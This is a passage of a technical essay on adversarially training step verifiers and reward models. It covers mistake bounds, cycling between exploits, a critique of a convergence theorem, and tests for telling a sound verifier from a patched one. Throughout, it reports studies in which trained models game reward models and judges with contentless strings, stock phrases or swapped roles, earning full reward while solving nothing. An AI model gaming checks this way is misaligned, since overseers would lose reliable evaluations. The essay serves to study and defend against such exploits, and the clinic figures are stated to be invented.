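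A verifier trained on *m* recordings must either wrongly reject a valid step in at least 3 out of 64 exchanges, however large *m* is, or accept an invalid step at a rate proportional to *n*/*m*. A verifier that trains on its own exchanges with the prover can accept invalid steps at a rate of about 1/*m* and wrongly reject valid ones at about *n*/*m*, ignoring logarithmic factors. Its advantage therefore grows in proportion to *n*. But the proved constant is only about 0.001 if a third of the smaller collection is invalid, so the theorem guarantees a real gap only when *n* is many thousands. The theorem proves that interaction can matter a lot, but it does not establish how much it matters for language models.

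The same thing could easily happen in the clinic. Suppose the prover correctly concludes that the pharmacist has met the reporting duty, and the verifier rejects this because the auditor isn't described as a colleague. The prover might then try the auditor instead. If the recordings were made with an expert who accepts the correct step, they would never contain that second attempt.

If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the developers have them all, a program can label each new step by checking whether it belongs to one of them, so an expert doesn't have to be present throughout. But the prover has to respond to the verifier that the developers are training, because the prover's responses determine which steps need labels.

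### What a mistake bound leaves out

A limit of nine mistakes doesn't restrict when they happen. Eight could come in the first week and the ninth ten years later. A long period without a fooling step would be reassuring only if the developers knew how many candidates had survived. Majority voting can make at most three more mistakes when eight candidates survive and none when only one does, but nobody can count the surviving settings of a neural network in this way.

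The limit also counts only mistakes on steps that somebody submits. If no prover ever tries an exploit, the majority can be wrong about it forever without exceeding the limit. Juneja and colleagues' verifier still accepted misapplied theorems after training, apparently because its opponent rarely produced them. To be sure of soundness, developers would need the surviving candidates to reject every invalid step that anyone could write.

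Balcan and colleagues convert their mistake bounds into error rates under further assumptions. For example, suppose a verifier can make at most one false acceptance and 44 wrong rejections. After training on roughly 7,000 problems and testing on a further set, it can keep the share of new problems that end in faulty reasoning to about 0.1%. It wrongly rejects a valid step on up to about 5% of new problems. The guarantee requires new problems to come from the same distribution as the training problems, and it requires the prover to stay the same, although the prover may react to verdicts while working on a problem. A sneaky prover that trains against the finished verifier breaks the second assumption.

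Even one wrong label can invalidate the argument, because it may eliminate the correct candidate. In the earlier labelling example, 57% of the steps in the fooling set were actually valid, so a learner that discarded every candidate contradicted by the first label would more likely than not lose the correct one. *Verify to Amplify* leaves open both the problem of noisy labels and the case where no candidate is perfect.

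No candidate is likely to be perfect for ordinary language, since annotators disagree about whether "some" implies "not all". Balcan and colleagues addressed imperfect candidates in 2025, for problems from a fixed distribution. In this setting, the learner can get close to the best candidate's error rate but isn't guaranteed to beat it. If the learner has every correct solution to each training problem and the number of possible steps is finite, this error rate can be the share of problems on which the verifier accepts any faulty solution or rejects a correct one. Otherwise, the solutions must come from a fixed distribution too. In either case, with 1,000 candidates and 99% confidence, getting within 2 percentage points of the best candidate's error rate takes about 61,000 examples. When one candidate is perfect, getting an error below 2% takes only about 580. If even the best candidate accepts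 some invalid steps, a prover that finds them can keep using them, however long the loop runs.

The biggest difference from real training is that the learner in these proofs permanently discards any candidate that a label rules out. Retraining a neural network only adjusts its weights to fit the current training mixture, so the network can repeat a mistake that an earlier round had corrected. The best verifier in the theory must also calculate the dimension of the set of surviving candidates before each verdict, which Balcan and colleagues acknowledge may take too much computation.

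### A cycle between two exploits

Forgetting can keep the loop going forever, even with only two exploits. Suppose the clinic's prover can either swap the pharmacist and the auditor or infer from "The manager doubts that the pharmacist warned the auditor" that the warning took place. Each time, the developers retrain the verifier only on the latest steps that fooled it, so it learns to reject those steps but forgets how to reject the other exploit.

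| Round | Prover's exploit | Verifier after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Role swap | Rejects swaps, accepts doubts |
| 2 | Doubt | Rejects doubts, accepts swaps |
| 3 | Role swap | Rejects swaps, accepts doubts |
| 4 | Doubt | Rejects doubts, accepts swaps |

The verifier after round 4 is no better than the one after round 2, even though each round cuts the fooling rate for the latest exploit from 100% to zero. The counting argument doesn't apply here, because the verifier goes back to accepting swaps after a label has marked one as invalid.

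Replay ends the cycle if the verifier can learn both fixes at once. After round 2, the training mixture contains swaps and doubts, the retrained verifier rejects both, and the prover has no exploits left. With more exploits, the weight given to old ones also matters. If every round has equal weight, the first round still has 10% of the total after ten rounds. If each round has twice the weight of the one before, as in the mixture used by Kim and Lee, the first has only about 0.1%, and the verifier might forget it. Their experiment had only two rounds, too few for this to matter much.

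There is little direct evidence about how much replay helps a step verifier. Juneja and colleagues replay errors from past versions of their opponent, but they didn't test training without replay. In SPC, the critic lost most of its first-round gain in the second round even though it trained on data from both rounds, so replay doesn't prevent every setback.

Replay can't end the cycle if the verifier is unable to hold both fixes, perhaps because it is too small. A verifier that always rejects swaps and always accepts doubts is then completely exposed to any prover that knows this. The developers could do better by keeping two versions of the verifier and choosing one at random for each step, much as the ANLI researchers did with their copies of RoBERTa. If they choose the version that rejects swaps with probability *p*, and the prover submits a swap with probability *q*, the fooling rate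 is

*q*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *q*)*p*

When *p* is one half, the rate is 50% whatever the prover does. If *q* is also one half, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Training could settle here permanently, with the prover still succeeding half the time.

The same calculation works for exploits that succeed at different rates. If an unguarded swap works 90% of the time and an unguarded doubt 30%, the developers do best to guard against swaps three quarters of the time and against doubts the rest. Each exploit then succeeds in 22.5% of attempts. With ten equally effective exploits and room for nine fixes, the equilibrium fooling rate is still 10%.

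Real models don't switch strategies outright, but gradual learning can also cycle. Suppose the verifier and prover keep adjusting *p* and *q* slightly, each in the direction that helps it. As the prover uses more swaps, the verifier guards against them more. The prover then moves towards doubts, and the verifier shifts to guarding against those. If both adjust at the same time in steps of a fixed size, they circle the equilibrium and drift further from it.

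### The convergence theorem for APRM

Juneja and colleagues cite this kind of cycling as their reason for penalising both players in APRM for moving away from the starting model and rewarding them for variety. They present a theorem that, with these terms, optimistic gradient descent-ascent converges to a unique Nash equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that the distance to the equilibrium shrinks geometrically. This optimiser also uses the gradient from the previous step, which dampens the cycling.

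Their argument has three steps:

1. The added terms make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy. In other words, the objective curves downwards by at least a fixed amount, so each player has a single best reply to any strategy of its opponent.
2. The game as a whole is therefore strongly monotone. Write *F* for the two players' gradients combined, with the sign reversed. Strong monotonicity means that for some positive μ and any two pairs of strategies *z* and *z′*, ⟨*F*(*z*) − *F*(*z′*), *z* − *z′*⟩ ≥ μ‖*z* − *z′*‖².
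3. In a strongly monotone game, the optimiser converges at a linear rate.

The proof in their appendix covers only the third step. It assumes strong monotonicity and relies on earlier work for the main inequality. The second step doesn't follow from the first.

A game's payoffs can be strongly concave in each player's own choice without the game being strongly monotone. Suppose two players choose numbers *x* and *y* between −1 and 1, and receive *xy* − 0.01*x*² and *xy* − 0.01*y*² respectively. Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own number, but both players gain by moving in the same direction. The game therefore has three equilibria: both choose 0, both choose 1, or both choose −1. A strongly monotone game has only one. To make this game strongly monotone, the coefficients of the penalties on *x*² and *y*² would have to be larger than 0.5, rather than 0.01.

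In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the terms that link the players cancel out, so any positive amount of this regularisation is enough. APRM isn't zero-sum, which Juneja and colleagues present as a difference from earlier adversarial methods. The verifier's opponent earns 1 point for fooling it and 0 for failing, while the verifier loses 1 point when fooled and gains 1 for catching the error.

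The condition fails with these rewards in the game with two exploits. Let *z′* be the equilibrium, where *p* and *q* are both one half, and let *z* be the point where both are higher by a small amount *d*. On the left of the inequality, the rewards contribute −2*d*². With both regularisation weights at the listed value of 0.01, the penalties and bonuses contribute about +0.16*d*². The total is negative, so the game isn't strongly monotone. The regularisation would have to be more than twelve times as strong to make the total positive.

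Doubling the opponent's rewards would make the linking terms cancel in this small game. No rescaling makes them cancel in the full game, because the opponent loses a point for a valid rewrite regardless of the verifier's verdict, while the verifier's reward depends on that verdict.

Training doesn't necessarily diverge. In the two-exploit game, even this weak regularisation turns the outward drift into a slow inward spiral if the update steps are small enough. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the real training was stable, but the extra terms and the optimiser may well have stabilised it, since solver accuracy fell when the researchers removed either the variety bonus or the optimiser.

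Another limitation is that the theorem applies to the probabilities assigned to outputs, but training changes a neural network's weights. An objective that is concave in the probabilities usually isn't concave in the weights. The proof also assumes a limit on how fast the gradients change, and the penalties and bonuses exceed that limit as any probability approaches zero. In a footnote, Juneja and colleagues accept that there may be no single set of weights that produces the equilibrium and that gradient-based training may not find it. They don't claim to have found it.

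Even if a verifier reaches an equilibrium, it may still be unsound. In the two-exploit game, the prover succeeds half the time at equilibrium because the verifier can't learn both fixes. Exploits can also remain undetected at equilibrium if the prover has limited abilities, because equilibrium means only that this particular prover can't do better. The earlier results that match verifier-led equilibria with soundness avoid both problems by assuming that a perfect verifier is available and that the prover can write any solution. Without those assumptions, training can settle completely while the clinic's verifier still accepts that the pharmacist met the reporting duty by warning a journalist.

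## Testing whether the verifier is sound or only patched

A falling fooling rate and stable training would not show that the clinic's verifier still accepts the argument about the journalist, and a good benchmark score might not either. The best step verifier that Rahman and colleagues trained scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, above GPT-4o's 61.9, yet provers trained against verifiers of this kind soon earned nearly full reward for wrong answers.

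Five tests can help show whether a verifier has learned more about validity or has only lost its known weaknesses. The developers freeze the verifier before running them.

| Test | What goes in | What to measure | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| New adversary | A freshly trained adversary with a different reward | Share of its invalid steps that the verifier accepts | Resistance to other adversaries |
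| Held-out family | Invalid steps of a kind kept out of every training round | False acceptance rate before and after retraining | Resistance to kinds of error nobody has listed |
| Replay | Fooling steps from every earlier round | False acceptance rate for each round | Anything about new exploits |
| Search effort | Several attack runs with a fixed budget | Tries or training steps before the first confirmed fooling step | Whether a larger budget would succeed |
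| Valid steps | Valid steps, including some that resemble the exploits | Share that the verifier accepts | Soundness |

The verifier's prompt and acceptance threshold have to stay the same throughout. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, reports that changing the prompt template alone can shift a model judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, which could easily hide the effect of retraining or be mistaken for it.

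### Attacking a retrained model again

A few recent studies have retrained a model on the inputs that fooled it and then attacked it again. Most of them tested models that score whole answers, so they are indirect evidence about step verifiers.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) give the clearest case of patching in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a language model to write counselling replies, using a reward model that predicts which replies psychologists would prefer. The language model learned habits that the reward model overvalued, such as starting most replies with "Okay". The researchers then built about 15,000 pairs, each comparing a reply that had none of the known habits with a reply that had at least one, and added them to the reward model's original 30,000 examples.

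The retrained reward model's accuracy on the usual test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When a new language model trained against it, the reward kept rising while an independent measure of counselling quality rose and then fell, just as before. The new exploits were mostly different from the old ones. The budget was modest, since a standard run in this study has 200 training steps of 512 replies each. One possible cause is that the original reward model helped choose the preferred reply in each new pair, so the pairs may have passed on some of its errors.

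Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied models that read a question, a reference answer and a response, and decide whether the response is correct. They found that many of these judges accept responses with no content, such as a colon or "Thought process:". They retrained a judge on its usual 160,000 examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. The judge learned to reject nearly all of the ten contentless responses in their test, though none of them appeared in the added data. On one set of general reasoning questions, it falsely accepted a blank response 0.1% of the time, compared with 11.5% for a judge trained without the extra examples. The retrained judge still agreed closely with human judgements.

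Despite this apparent generalisation, the extra training removed the known weakness but did almost nothing about others. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) attacked both judges with new strings. Its program builds strings of one to seven tokens from text that a model considers likely, starting from 50 questions per model and dataset, and keeps the strings that turn a "no" into a "yes". For 9.6% of questions in the MATH benchmark, at least one string that worked on other models fooled the retrained judge, compared with 10.8% for the judge without the extra examples. On three other datasets, the two judges differed by less than half a percentage point.

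Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) got a somewhat better result in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*. They trained an adversary to write replies that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. Human judges confirmed that 79% to 100% of its attacks on three leading reward models succeeded. Training one adversary took about 192 GPU-hours. The researchers then retrained a smaller reward model from scratch, adding about 1,000 adversarial pairs each round, and stopped after two rounds because the same attack no longer worked.

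That stopping rule tests only one kind of attack. But ordinary training, without an adversary, could also run two to three times as long against the retrained model before the replies became worse than at the start. Retraining therefore gave some protection against a different kind of pressure, though it only delayed the failure. Attacks on one of the leading models rarely worked on another, so developers can't rely on steps that fooled someone else's verifier.

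Such follow-up attacks are still uncommon. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of verifier errors in *Checking the Checkers*. Only seven tested a defence against exploitable false acceptances while a model was training against the verifier, and each of those seven covered one task or a few models.

### Checking that the attack can succeed

A failed attack is informative only if the same attack works on a verifier with known weaknesses. Developers should therefore run every attack on the original verifier as well as the retrained one.

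Li and colleagues trained a small language model on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the reward, ten times with the original Qwen3-30B judge and ten times with a retrained one. False acceptances came to dominate in five of the ten runs with the original judge and in none with the retrained one. The average number per run, out of 8,000 outputs, was 655 with the original judge and 42 with the retrained one. Most of the original judge's false acceptances were empty answers, which Li and colleagues say were not among the strings used in retraining, so in this case retraining fixed more than the exploits it covered.

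A single attack run would have missed the original judge's weakness half the time, but five runs would all have missed it only 3% of the time. Even ten clean runs are compatible with a takeover rate of up to 26%.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with another judge, Omni-Judge, even the original version survived because the small model never found the weaknesses that Li and colleagues already knew about. If the researchers had tested only the retrained version, its survival would have looked like a success.

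The same controls apply to search effort. Developers should run the attack several times and report the median number of tries before the first fooling step. They should record a run that reaches its limit without success as "more than the limit", because leaving it out would make the verifier look easier to fool than it is. Kirchner and colleagues, for instance, stopped their sneaky-only attacks at 8,000 training steps, so a failed attack shows only that an exploit would have taken more than that many steps.

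### Holding out a family of exploits

Developers can test for generalisation more directly by sorting the exploits into families and leaving one out of training. If the clinic's verifier trains on role swaps and doubted reports, they can test it on steps that apply a rule to a case the rule doesn't cover.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test. They trained each judge only on strings that fooled models from its own family, then tested it on strings from other model families. The table gives the percentage of questions on which at least one string fooled the judge.

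| Judge and choice of training strings | Own family, before | Own family, after | Other families, before | Other families, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge, strings as found | 99.1 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Omni-Judge, balanced across nine classes | 99.1 | 0.2 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, strings as found | 99.4 | 3.7 | 98.3 | 0.4 |

The first row shows a patched verifier. Retraining stopped all the familiar strings from fooling the judge but made it no safer against the others. On one dataset, 99% of the remaining successful strings imitated the heading of the reference answer, a trick that was very rare in the training strings. Giving each class of string equal weight reduced the problem by about two thirds. But the training pool contained one or two strings of that rare class, so the 10% shows how well the judge generalizes from very few examples, not how it handles a class it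 has never seen.

The Qwen3-30B judge generalised almost completely from the same kind of training. A held-out test's result therefore depends on the verifier and on which family the developers leave out. They should repeat the test with each family left out in turn, and also train one verifier with the held-out family included. If that verifier can't learn to reject the family either, a poor held-out result may be due to bad labels or a model that is too small.

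These strings contain no reasoning, and a judge could be trained to reject them without learning anything about entailment. A role swap is harder for the step verifier to detect because it reads like an ordinary sentence. No one has published a comparable test on natural-language entailment steps, although the misapplied theorems that Juneja and colleagues describe suggest what such a test might show.

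### Old exploits and valid steps

For the replay test, developers should hold some of each round's fooling steps out of training. Omni-Judge's 0.0% in the table was measured on strings it had trained on, so memory alone could explain it. If a verifier rejects the fooling steps it trained on but accepts the held-out ones, it has memorised examples. If the fooling steps it accepts come mainly from early rounds, it has forgotten old fixes. Results should be broken down by round because an overall average would hide the difference between these problems.

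The test with valid steps reveals when a verifier is merely too strict. When Li and colleagues trained Omni-Judge on only five strings, strings from other families fooled it on 1.25% of questions, the lowest rate of any version. But it accepted only 83.5% of correct answers, while the balanced version accepted all of them.

Published step verifiers also vary widely in this respect. In a comparison by Agrawal and colleagues, one accepts 95% of valid steps and 69% of invalid ones, while another accepts 52% and 26%. By the earlier odds formula, acceptance by the stricter verifier doubles the odds that a step is valid, while acceptance by the lenient one multiplies them by only about 1.4. But few developers would want a verifier that rejects nearly half of valid steps.

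The test should include valid steps that closely resemble the exploits. For the clinic, these could be correct sentences in which the pharmacist and the auditor swap places, such as "The auditor received a warning from the pharmacist." A verifier that has learned to reject all such swaps will wrongly reject these sentences.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose a frozen adversary writes 300 independent invalid steps, and the verifier rejects them all. If its true false acceptance rate for this adversary is *r*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *r*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

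*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For *n* clean trials, dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer.

If the chance of fooling the verifier on any one try is at most 1%, a prover with 50 independent tries could still have up to a 39% chance of fooling it at least once. To show that this overall chance is below 5%, the developers would need about 2,900 trials in which the verifier is never fooled.

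The calculation also makes assumptions that are easy to violate:

- If the adversary wrote ten rewordings of each of 30 ideas, and rewordings always pass or fail together, there were really only 30 trials. The limit rises to 9.5%.
- If the labeller mistakes half of the fooling steps for valid ones, the limit doubles to about 2%.
- If the developers repeat the test after every round and stop at the first clean result, a verifier at the 1% limit has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten rounds.

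To avoid the last problem, they should run the final test only once, on fresh trials. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of attacks on classifiers, similarly compares a final attack, designed after the defence is complete, to evaluating a model on its test data.

Even a correct upper limit applies only to the adversary that wrote the steps. Li and colleagues searched for new exploits in text the retrained judges were themselves likely to generate, and report 0 successes out of 50 for Omni-Judge. If those were independent trials, the upper limit is about 6%. But 3,954 new strings they collected from two other models fooled the balanced version of Omni-Judge about 12% of the time. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but a developer who had run only the first search would have been far too optimistic.

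### Estimating the exploits nobody has seen

When an adversary does find fooling steps, their variety gives a clue about what remains. Suppose it makes 5,000 tries and finds 400 fooling steps, which the developers sort into 30 types. Twelve of the types appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next fooling step belongs to an unseen type is

(types that appear once) / (all fooling steps) = 12/400 = 3%

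This is because, if we remove one of the 400 steps at random, the chance that its type is missing from the other 399 is exactly 12 in 400, and the next fooling step should be about as likely to be new. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 types that appeared only once, and anything from about 1% to 5% is plausible. We also can't tell from it how many types remain, because the 3% could be a single exploit or hundreds of very rare ones.

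Suppose retraining fixes all 30 known types and nothing else, while the adversary keeps writing the same mixture of steps. It fooled the old verifier on 8% of tries, and 3% of those successes would involve unseen types, so it should fool the new verifier on about 0.24% of tries. At that rate, the verifier has a 49% chance of passing the test with 300 clean trials, but over 1,000 tries, the adversary has a 91% chance of fooling it at least once.

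The results depend on what counts as a type of invalid step. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulated rule systems in which models kept finding loopholes through 100 rounds of patching. Many patches blocked only the wording of an exploit, so models could reuse the same mechanism in different words. Developers who classify by wording will keep finding new types, while those who classify by mechanism may group an exploit they have fixed with a variant they haven't. At a minimum, different people should be able to sort the same steps in the same way. Li and colleagues found that a rule-based program and two language models agreed almost perfectly when sorting steps into their nine classes.

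### Why a new optimiser voids both figures

Both calculations describe the steps that one adversary tends to write. A new optimiser, such as a different training method or reward, changes those tendencies, so the new adversary's most common exploit can be one that the old adversary almost never used.

The old limit on the fooling rate is still useful if the adversary changes only a little. If the new adversary makes no step more than *k* times as likely as the old one did, its fooling rate is at most *k* times as high. Choosing the best of 50 samples makes any step at most 50 times as likely, so a 1% limit becomes a 50% limit. Training the adversary has no such cap and can make a rare exploit hundreds of times as likely, which raises the limit above 100% and makes it useless. The Good–Turing estimate fails for the same reason, because a type absent from the first 400 fooling steps could account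 for nearly all of the next 400.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with process reward models for mathematics in *Reward Under Attack*. They first used the models' gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions, running each search for 1,000 iterations. For the smallest model, from the Skywork family, the best tokens raised the average score of flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. For a Qwen model, the best tokens lowered the average from 0.29 to 0.25, so that model seemed robust.

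The researchers then trained a language model with the Qwen model's score as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the language model was getting perfect scores and solving none of the problems. It had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence isn't an invalid inference, so an entailment verifier might be right to accept it, but the gradient search hadn't revealed that the score was so easy to exploit.

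On the solutions the search was optimising, the Qwen model's score fell from 0.66 without added tokens to 0.44 with 100, which suggests that the search had gone wrong. Inserting odd text may itself have caused some of the fall, but an effective attack should rarely make its target less likely to accept. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that existing attacks may work badly against a new defence because researchers tuned them to older ones.

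There is also no standard set of attacks that would settle whether a verifier is sound or only patched. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences that their designers had already tried to attack, and no single strategy would have broken all thirteen. Combining attacks can also work when each one fails alone. According to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alibaba's commercial judge resisted conventional attacks, but optimised text followed by a long irrelevant ending raised the average score it gave from about 1.5 to over 6.

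### The tests applied to the clinic

The results below are invented. The clinic's developers have retrained their verifier for four rounds on role swaps and doubted reports, the only exploits their original adversary uses. They excluded from training any steps that apply a rule to a case it doesn't cover, such as the warning to a journalist. The new adversary has a different reward and learns to write mostly such steps.

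| Invented result | Before retraining | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the usual benchmark | 86% | 93% |
| Valid steps accepted | 93% | 92% |
| New role swaps and doubted reports accepted | 40% | 1% |
| Kept-back fooling steps from rounds 1 to 4 accepted | not applicable | 1% |
| Median tries to a first fooling step, original adversary | 2 | 69 |
| Held-out family accepted | 38% | 36% |
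| Median tries to a first fooling step, new adversary | 2 | 2 |

In the first five rows, the retrained verifier is more accurate, has lost nothing it had learned before, accepts almost as many valid steps, and is much harder for the original adversary to fool. But it is hardly any better at rejecting the held-out family, where the two-point difference is well within sampling error for tests of 300 steps. The verifier has learned to handle two kinds of mistake without learning to check whether a rule applies.

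The usual benchmark misses this because it has so few such steps that accepting all of them barely lowers the verifier's accuracy.

The developers could now train on the held-out family too, and the verifier would probably learn to reject the argument about the journalist. They would then need to hold out a different family for the next test.
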